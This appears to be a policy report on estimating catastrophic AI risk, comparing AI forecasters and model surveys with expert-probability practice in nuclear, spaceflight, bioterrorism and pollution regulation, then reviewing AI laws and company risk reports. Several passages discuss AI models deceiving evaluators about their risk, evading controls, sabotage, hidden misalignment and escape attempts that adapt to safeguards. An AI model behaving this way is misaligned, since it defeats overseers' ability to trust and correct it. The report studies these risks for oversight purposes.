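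AIRO also chooses its models by general capability, whereas the systems that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench were built or tuned for forecasting, or came from other developers. Cassi's system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, filters the search results and combines several models. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) is a reason not to assume that the most capable model is the best forecaster.

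Instructions that help with ordinary questions may hurt with unusual ones. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for forecasting next quarter's car sales, but whether it applies to AI catastrophe was one of the main disagreements between the sceptics and the concerned group in 2023. A bot with this prompt would therefore be biased towards the sceptics' view from the start.

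### The same answer from 241 models

If AI models had independent views of AI risk, a large survey of them might be informative. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers to 241 models from 33 developers. It asked for the probability of human extinction or a similar loss of human power through AI, with no deadline. The results were far more uniform than the researchers' own:

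| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training that shapes how they respond. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have drawn on them without saying so. A regulator who saw only the models' answers might wrongly conclude that researchers agree.

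Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did. They may be converging on the truth, or they may simply share more training data. Kauk used only one English wording, so the survey cannot show whether the models are as sensitive to wording as human researchers were in 2022.

### AI judging AI

Using AI to estimate the danger of AI can be criticized as circular, partly because it risks double counting. If a model's estimate of 10% comes from expert surveys, it adds nothing to those surveys, and a regulator who cites both is using the same evidence twice. Publication can make this worse, because AIRO's models can find LEAP's results and AIRO's own earlier figures online, and LEAP's experts can look at AIRO before they next answer. The gap between AIRO's and LEAP's results suggests the models' estimates are not simply copied, but it doesn't make the two sources independent.

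The companies that build the models also have a stake in the models' risk estimates. Ordinary training in how to discuss AI safety could raise or lower those estimates, even if the developer never tampered with a particular forecast.

The objection is strongest for loss of control. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model is hiding harmful goals, and asks the model for the probability of disaster. A trustworthy model might say 1% because it judges the risk to be low, and a deceptive one might say 1% to avoid restrictions. If both are equally likely to give that answer, it is no evidence of whether the model is deceptive. This matters much less when a model estimates the size of a typical ransom, because people can check that estimate against other sources.

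However, Kauk cites research showing that language models can partly predict which questions they will get right and can describe some habits they acquired in training. If this self-knowledge improves, models' estimates might contain information about AI risk that outsiders lack. In the survey, the estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Better self-knowledge could explain this rise, but so could differences in training. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answers change.

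### What cheap repetition can and cannot fix

Kauk's survey took 3,330 queries and cost about $35, or roughly a cent per answer. A three-round human Delphi study usually takes three to four months. Models also don't tire, and a fresh copy can't anchor on a previous answer because it has no memory of one.

Repetition removes random variation. In Kauk's data, the reliability of a single answer was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means that repeated runs of a model always agree. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.85. But no number of runs removes an error that they all share. If b is the shared error, s the random scatter of a single answer and n the number of runs, then

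expected squared error = b² + s²/n

Suppose the right answer is 1%, but a model's answers average 10% with a scatter of 3 percentage points. The typical error is 9.5 points for a single run, 9.1 for the average of five runs and 9.0 for the average of a thousand. The average of a thousand runs would look extremely precise but still be about ten times too high.

Repetition is more useful for finding out what an estimate depends on. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the ice-sheet briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. An analyst could also remove one piece of evidence at a time, or ask for the risk with and without a proposed rule, as AIRO's launch paper has begun to do. If a model's estimates are all double the true risk, the ratio between the two answers is still right. The ratio will be wrong if the model's estimate of the rule's effect is wrong, for example because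 it wrongly assumes that companies will comply.

Regulators could give a panel of models test questions like Cooke's. The answers would have to be newer than the models' training data and impossible to find online. Asking human experts the same questions would show whether the models were more accurate than the experts or only more consistent.

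## How other regulators have used expert probabilities

Regulators in other fields began using expert probabilities decades before anyone sought them for AI. These probabilities were often for accidents that had never happened. Some of those accidents have happened since, so the estimates can be partly tested.

### Reactors that had never melted

By 1975 about 50 commercial nuclear plants were running in the United States. They had accumulated some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. The risk to the public therefore had to be estimated by calculation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) provided the estimate. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the work, which took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

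Rasmussen's team built its estimate from event trees and fault trees. The analysts had failure records for pumps, pipes and valves, but had to rely more on judgement for rarer failures and operators' mistakes. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, or from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

The executive summary turned this into a notorious comparison. It put the chance of an accident at 100 reactors killing 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. But this counted only people who died soon after the accident. Elsewhere, the summary describes an accident that would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Its chance was one in a million per reactor-year, or 1 in 10,000 per year for 100 reactors. An accident that eventually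 gave more than 1,000 people cancer was therefore about a hundred times as likely as the one in the meteorite comparison.

In 1977 the commission asked the physicist Harold Lewis and six colleagues to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the stated uncertainty was too small, though they couldn't say by how much. The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the study dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. Other errors made the risk look higher, because the analysts had often chosen cautious values out of regulatory habit and gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident.

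Lewis and colleagues also called the study "inscrutable". Reviewers could not follow a calculation from beginning to end, so they could not check it properly.

The nuclear industry's research institute had commissioned its own critiques. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and that its error range was too narrow by a factor of 13. People with different views of the size of the risk thus agreed that Rasmussen's team had been overconfident.

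In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. It kept the method, which Lewis and colleagues had called sound and wanted the commission to use more widely. They thought the study's main strength was showing which kinds of accident mattered most. The study had found that small leaks, operator errors and routine disturbances contributed heavily to the risk, and they complained that the commission's research and rules did not reflect this.

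Six months after their report, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and much of the core melted. The earlier study had correctly pointed to this sort of accident, even though nobody could trust its estimate of the total risk.

### A more careful second attempt

The commission later repeated the exercise for five plants in a study called NUREG-1150. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, the study's procedure for consulting experts was a response to Lewis's criticisms and to those of a second committee, which reviewed an early draft in 1987.

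The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) describes a procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Seven panels of three to ten people considered only the questions that most affected the results and lacked widely accepted data, such as how much pressure a containment building could withstand. Specialists trained the experts in estimating probabilities, warned them about overconfidence and gave them practice questions with known answers. The experts then had one to four months to study the evidence and run calculations. They met to discuss their methods but did not reveal their numbers, because the organisers feared that people would move their estimates towards the group's. Each expert gave estimates in a private interview and later checked the written record. The analysts gave each expert's estimates equal weight.

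This was far more effort than any AI panel has spent on a single quantity, and the commission still described the resulting risk distributions as subjective. Two research programmes had used expert panels to estimate how often strong earthquakes would strike each site. The commission's staff considered the two programmes equally valid and published results based on each.

The last part of the same study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perspectives and Uses*, reports that for internal causes such as equipment failure, the upper end of each plant's 90% range was 10 to 100 times the lower end. It advises caution with any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because at that level unmodelled accidents may matter more than those in the calculation. It also advises regulators to ask how much of the distribution lies below a limit, rather than compare a single number with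 it. For example, a plant whose median is exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of exceeding it.

The 1975 study had also used two of the five plants as its models, and both now had lower median estimates. At Surry in Virginia, analysts had discovered that pump seals could fail, which raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold. But the owners had also connected the safety systems of the plant's two reactors so that each could back up the other, which more than offset the increase. The estimates had changed partly because the analysts knew more and partly because the plants were safer. These two studies were 15 years apart, but in AI both kinds of change happen between one model and the next, often within months.

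### Numerical safety goals

The commission adopted safety goals in 1986. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to either its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying of cancer. The 1975 study put an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident at about 1 in 1,600, so on that figure a plant could add at most about 1 in 1.6 million. Because the number of deaths also depends on weather, evacuation and other factors, engineers usually use a simpler benchmark, a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

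These goals guide the commission's decisions, but a plant does not pass or fail on its calculated risk alone. The commission requires backup cooling, containment buildings and safety margins whatever the estimated risk, so an error in the calculation can mislead the regulator without removing the physical protection.

### Predicted and observed core damage

Power reactors worldwide had eight core-damage accidents in their first 15,000 or so reactor-years, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years. Counting only core melts gives about one every 3,700, with a 95% interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. That central estimate is just outside the range that Rasmussen's team gave in 1975. If the team's best estimate of one in 20,000 had applied to every reactor in the world, the chance of eight or more accidents would have been about one in 800,000.

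However, the 1975 study covered only American water-cooled reactors. The eight accidents include Chernobyl, where the reactor had a very different design, and three meltdowns at Fukushima that followed the same tsunami and so are hardly independent. American commercial plants have had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate was right, the chance of at least one melt by now was roughly one in five. The American record is therefore compatible with the estimate, but also with a risk several times higher.

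Fifty years of operation have not shown whether the best-known estimate of reactor risk was right to within a factor of five. But that record is strong evidence against extremely low estimates for the industry as a whole. If every reactor in the world had a core-damage frequency of one in a million per year, the chance of even one accident in 15,000 reactor-years would have been about 1.5%.

### NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle

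NASA both operated the Space Shuttle and judged whether it was safe to fly. After the Challenger broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared the failure estimates he had heard while serving on the presidential commission. They ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures generally came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. For the main engines alone, Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that they would cause a mission to fail:

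| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers disagreed among themselves almost as much as they did with the managers, and the manufacturer's engineers were among the optimists.

Feynman preferred to estimate risk from past failures. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs gave perhaps 1 in 50, and unusual care might reduce that to 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. For the main engines, Feynman noted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more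 unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Since each engine ran for 500 seconds a mission, this implied a risk of at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

NASA officials objected that rocket statistics came from unmanned flights. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

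The Shuttle's flight record could not have settled the argument. Before Challenger's last flight, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The chance of that was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. The record therefore supported the managers' estimate only slightly more than the engineers'.

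The near misses were much more informative. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the solid rockets on several flights before a seal failure destroyed the Challenger. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. Each flight that survived made the next one seem safer, and officials gradually loosened the standards for approving flights.

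NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance would have been about one in a million. The record effectively rules out the managers' figure, though it does not prove that the risk was exactly 1 in 100.

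After Challenger, NASA gradually adopted the kind of probabilistic analysis used in the nuclear industry. In 2011 its analysts applied their latest model to the whole history of the Shuttle and estimated that the risk had fallen from roughly 1 in 10 on the early flights to 1 in 90 on the last ones. Even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 may have understated the risk in 1986. But the analysts had built their knowledge of how both vehicles were lost into the model, so its agreement with the record is weak evidence that it would have predicted the losses.

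### Attackers who choose

The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The department wanted to rank 28 biological agents, such as anthrax and smallpox, so that the government could decide which vaccines, drugs and detectors to buy. It used a long event tree that ran from a group's choice of agent and target to the number of casualties. Experts supplied many of the probabilities, including the chances that terrorists would make particular choices. The assessment ran into trouble because terrorists, unlike rocket seals, can look for the target where an attack would do the most harm.

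A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). It objected mainly that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as if they were random equipment failures, even though terrorists can watch what a government does and adjust.

In a hypothetical example, experts give an 80% chance that a group planning an attack would use agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 20% chance that it would use agent B, which would kill 800. An attack would therefore kill 960 people on average. The government then stockpiles a vaccine that cuts deaths from agent A to 100. If the experts' probabilities stay the same, average deaths fall to 240, and the vaccine appears to save 720 lives per attack. But if the group learns of the vaccine and switches to agent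 B, 800 people die, only 160 fewer than the original average. The 80% may have been an excellent estimate before the government stockpiled the vaccine, but it would no longer hold once the group changed its plans in response.

The committee recommended models in which the attacker chooses the best option available after seeing the defence. It also found the assessment needlessly complicated and objected that the department's rescaling of its results hid the absolute size of the risks. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected these problems.

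Models of a perfectly rational attacker are flawed too, because real groups have habits, limited skills and poor information. These models also need someone to judge what the attackers want. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues replied that no single method was likely to be adequate and that event trees could still be one of the methods used. An analyst can keep the same tree and ask the experts for new probabilities for each defence the government is considering.

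The department kept producing new versions, but nobody can say how accurate they were, because bioterrorism is rare. The best-known American case, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If no attack comes, the estimate may have been too high, the defences may have worked, or the country may have been lucky.

### Deaths from fine particles

Experts had a much easier task when the US Environmental Protection Agency asked them about fine particles, the soot and dust small enough to travel deep into the lungs. They could use large studies of real deaths. They were uncertain about how to interpret those studies, for example whether the particles caused the deaths or people in polluted cities died earlier for other reasons.

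The question was important because avoided deaths made up as much as 90% of the monetary benefits that the agency calculated for its air pollution rules. The agency had expressed its uncertainty mainly through the statistical error in a single study, which does not account for possible bias in the study. In 2002 another National Research Council committee urged the agency to improve how it estimated uncertainty and suggested using expert judgement.

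The agency's contractor interviewed 12 leading researchers individually and asked each how much the yearly death rate among American adults would fall if the average concentration of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. Ten of the 12 gave at least a 90% probability that the particles caused deaths, and the other two gave 70% and 35%. Most experts' central estimates were around a 1% fall in deaths, compared with the 0.6% implied by one of the main studies the agency had been using. The experts' ranges were also wider than the statistical error in the published studies.

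In September 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its daily limit on fine particles from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre. Its economic analysis reported a separate result for each expert instead of pooling their judgements. The estimated benefits in 2020 ranged from roughly $9 billion a year for the most sceptical expert to $75 billion for the least sceptical. The estimated costs were about $5.4 billion a year, so the benefits exceeded the costs whichever expert's judgement was used.

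The estimates did not determine the limit, because American law requires the agency to set these standards to protect health and forbids it to consider cost. The analysis instead informed the public and other parts of the government. In later analyses, the agency took its main estimates directly from published studies and used the experts' answers to illustrate the uncertainty.

Later research partly supports the experts' estimates. A 2012 follow-up of residents in six American cities found about 1.4% more deaths for each extra microgram, and a 2017 study of some 60 million older Americans found about 0.7%. Those results lie on either side of 1%. The studies are not a fully independent check, because they also compare people in more and less polluted places and could share the same biases. Still, the experts' figures can be compared with new evidence every few years, which is impossible for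 the bioterrorism assessment.

### What insurers can estimate

Insurers have to price terrorism risk even though attacks are rare and deliberate. Since 2002 the US government has shared the largest losses with them under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar programme for AI. It focuses mainly on the terrorism programme's annual "data call", in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them.

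The scenarios are specific. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday, with the wind at a stated speed. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers in the programme must answer, and more than 90% of the relevant ones do. The whole programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

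In the data call, the Treasury specifies an attack and insurers estimate how much would be lost if it happened. They don't estimate how likely it is, so the data call covers the scenarios and damages in Kaplan and Garrick's list but not the probabilities. This is sensible, because insurers know what buildings and business interruptions cost but have no special knowledge of terrorists' plans. But because insurers assume that the catastrophe happens, however implausible it is, the data call can't play down the least plausible AI catastrophes, which is what Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to do.

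*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed AI disaster scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Inventing new scenarios lets the underwriters at least try to estimate the risk of events nobody had considered before. Separating the teams matters because people who have spent weeks constructing a disaster may come to think it likely. But the underwriters would have no more past cases of AI catastrophe to learn from than the panels that forecast extinction.

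Market prices do not solve the problem either, because the government pays most terrorism losses above a certain level of damage, so an insurer's premium need not reflect its view of the worst attacks. The FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, argues that the government's programme was not built for cyber risk, and that terrorism probably accounts for only a fraction of the cyber losses companies want to insure. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are.

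A data call for AI could nevertheless be useful and cheap. Governments would learn which losses nobody had insured and which defences would reduce those losses most, but they would still need to get the probabilities from another source.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

Expert estimates were most useful where the experts understood the parts of the system, learned from results, showed their working and faced outside critics:

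| | Known components | Feedback | Open assumptions | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Mostly | Frequent for parts, rare for core melts | Poor in 1975, much better by 1990 | Thorough |
| Space Shuttle before 1986 | Partly | Plentiful, but managers explained it away | Poor | Mainly after the loss |
| Bioterrorism | Some agents, but not attackers' choices | Almost none | Partly secret | Thorough |
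| Fine particles | Well studied | New studies every few years | Good | Thorough |

Some AI risks have familiar components. A ransomware attack, for example, follows steps that security companies have recorded many times, and SaferAI's cyber models, described earlier, make use of this. The AI system itself is more like the Shuttle's main engine than a reactor. Feynman explained that manufacturers normally test an engine's materials first, then its parts, then the whole machine. NASA had the main engine designed and assembled all at once, so when a turbine blade cracked, the cause was hard to find. AI developers have even less information, because they train a model as a whole and cannot look up the failure rate of its parts.

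AI developers can run thousands of tests in a day to see how often a safeguard fails, which no reactor operator could do with a containment building. The nuclear commission made good use of evidence from small failures after the Lewis review, when it began to analyse minor incidents that could have led to core damage if something else had gone wrong. A developer wastes such evidence if it finds a model evading its controls and approves the next release because no harm resulted, which repeats NASA's reasoning about the Shuttle's seals. The evidence also goes out of date quickly, since a new model may fail in ways that the old one did not.

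Openness is easier to achieve because it depends more on people's choices than on the technology. Researchers have published several AI risk models with their assumptions, which anyone can challenge. But many of the test results that would show whether those assumptions are right belong to the developers. An outsider who cannot see those results is in much the same position as the reviewers who could not follow the 1975 study.

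Outside review was valuable in the nuclear case because Lewis's group had a year to work, official cooperation, members with different views on nuclear safety, and freedom to criticise the organisation that had appointed it. Checking the arithmetic alone would not have revealed that the stated uncertainty was far too small. Few AI risk estimates have been reviewed this way, though nothing about AI prevents it.

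The bioterrorism assessment failed because attackers adapt to defences, and openness and review cannot solve that problem. Criminals who misuse AI can switch to another model when a developer adds a safeguard, and an AI system trying to escape control might change its behaviour in response to safeguards. A regulator can ask experts to estimate the risk under each proposed safeguard, assuming attackers will adapt, but has little evidence to check their answers against.

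## What AI rules now require and how developers judge their own risk

American nuclear engineers can compare a reactor's estimated risk with a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. The three main rules for advanced AI (the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) set no such benchmark. Each requires developers to assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the method and largely decide how much risk is acceptable.

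### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. Independent experts led by Samwald, Bengio and Schaake wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign as a way of meeting those duties. The chapter covers "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control.

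For each of these risks, a developer writes scenarios, models how they might unfold, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code accepts a number, a verbal probability such as "unlikely" paired with a level of impact, or a single word such as "moderate", which doesn't state the probability separately. The Code requires "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are. The scenario models and expert panels described earlier are candidates.

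The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, usually by comparing the model with risk tiers it has written. According to CSET, the tiers must be measurable. The Code defines them by what a model can do, and developers may add risk estimates. Developers must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify their choices, but no official figure separates acceptable from unacceptable risk.

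Developers also have to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, a requirement the privacy association IAPP mentions in its summary. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and other people's forecasts. This is the easiest of the Code's estimates to check, because within a few years it will be clear whether the model has arrived.

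The law firm BCLP explains that a developer must send its risk analysis to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The Code also often calls for outside evaluators. The office can question the analysis, but it has to judge a word like "moderate" against the developer's own criteria.

### State laws and federal bills

California passed SB 53 in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

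SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition sets a threshold for the damage but not for the probability, so one company could treat a 1 in 1,000 chance as material while another dismissed a 1 in 100 chance.

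California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set their thresholds, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also report to the state on risks from models they use internally. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for falling short of a standard shared by all companies. New York's RAISE Act, amended to match California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027.

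| | What the developer produces | Numerical probability required? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | An estimate of probability and severity for each systemic risk, and a decision on whether it is acceptable | No, words and categories are enough | The EU AI Office, often with outside evaluators |
| SB 53 | A public framework and summaries of risk assessments | No, a description is enough | California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services |
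| RAISE Act | A similar framework and similar disclosures | No, a description is enough | New York's attorney general and a new office in its financial regulator |

Congress has not passed an equivalent. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members had proposed three major bills by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. Under any of these bills, officials would have to judge for themselves how dangerous a model is, while California officials mostly have to judge whether a company kept its commitments.

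### Why companies set thresholds for capabilities

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. Most instead set capability thresholds, which define what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards are required. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review that found capability thresholds in nine of 12 company policies.

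A company can check a capability threshold by testing a model before release, and it can repeat the test on the next model. To check a risk threshold, it would also have to estimate the attackers, the defences and the damage. A company that uses a capability threshold also doesn't have to announce how many deaths it would accept.

But every capability threshold depends on an implicit judgement about risk. Suppose a company adds safeguards once a model succeeds in one cyberattack out of five, and each success does $1 million of damage. With 1,000 attempts a year, the expected harm at the threshold is $200 million. With 10,000 attempts it is $2 billion, although the model is no more capable. Anterola and colleagues favour using risk models to set capability thresholds, then testing models against them. The company then doesn't have to estimate the probability of a disaster for each new release,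 but its threshold will be out of date if the number of attackers changes.

### Comparing three companies

Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had set their thresholds at different levels and defined them in different terms. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. It had called the right level unclear in an earlier version of its policy, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version. OpenAI's "High" threshold applies when a model can, for example, automate a whole cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

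The OpenAI and Google DeepMind thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much worse things would be with the model than without it. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

To compare them, Anterola and colleagues convert capabilities into expected yearly harm, using much the same formula as SaferAI. They then multiply the result by an exposure factor based on how widely available the model is. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use online, less than 1 for one restricted to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for one that anyone can download and modify.

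Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They calculate that the developer of a model able to carry out a complete attack would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion. That implies about $67 billion of added harm a year if the model were public. But the annual cost of cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, the added harm from a public model falls to about $13 billion and the permitted exposure rises to 7.5%. They present the other inputs as their own illustrative assumptions, and acknowledge that SB 53's $1 billion applies to one incident, whereas their total covers a year.

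Their proposed minimum threshold, which doesn't depend on these sums, would require safeguards once a model could at least sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing limit. None of the earlier models they list had done so, but in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six.

The threshold applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. This condition is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but it doesn't, because with the type of interval chosen, the lower end is above zero whenever even one attempt succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 64% chance in twenty, so whoever sets the number of attempts influences the result.

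Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence on biological weapons to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed measuring whether AI progress has sped up, and found that a threshold based on this could cover all three companies' wording. Such a threshold doesn't require estimating the probability of harm, but Anthropic's experience with a similar one shows that applying it still takes a lot of judgement.

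### Verbal probabilities in risk reports

Companies usually state the probability of a catastrophe in words rather than numbers. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is written as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough.

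One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe form of misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic cites four lines of evidence. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of the first two, which are experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the others, which are experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and a review of the training the models actually received.

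Whether two "unlikely"s and two "somewhat unlikely"s add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the four lines of evidence are independent and the starting point is 50%, multiplying the odds gives

0.176 × 0.176 × 0.429 × 0.429 = 0.0057

or a probability of about 0.6%. If all four are readings of the same evidence, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 22%, which few people would call very unlikely. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since the same company trained the models, designed the tests and interpreted the results. The report also contains a review of the assessment by Claude itself, which is open to the objections to AI judging AI.

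METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

### Staff surveys

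Developers often estimate how much AI is speeding up their own research by asking their staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used such a survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

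METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model was automating research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. A regulator who checked only whether Anthropic and its reviewer had reached the same conclusion would have missed that Anthropic's argument did not support that conclusion.

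Later surveys had similar problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for reporting a large speed-up without publishing the wording of the survey question or how long people spent answering it. These details matter because people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

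Interviews are even harder for outsiders to check. When Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

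### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the new threshold is met when both of two conditions hold. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than something like faster growth in computing power.

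Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

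In its November assessment, METR rightly said that an October figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have been a surprise. If we treat that as a 90% range around 1.97, the chance that the true figure was above two is about 48%. The public wording presented the company as below that threshold, even though the odds were nearly even.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it does not mean that a disaster is close.

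### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

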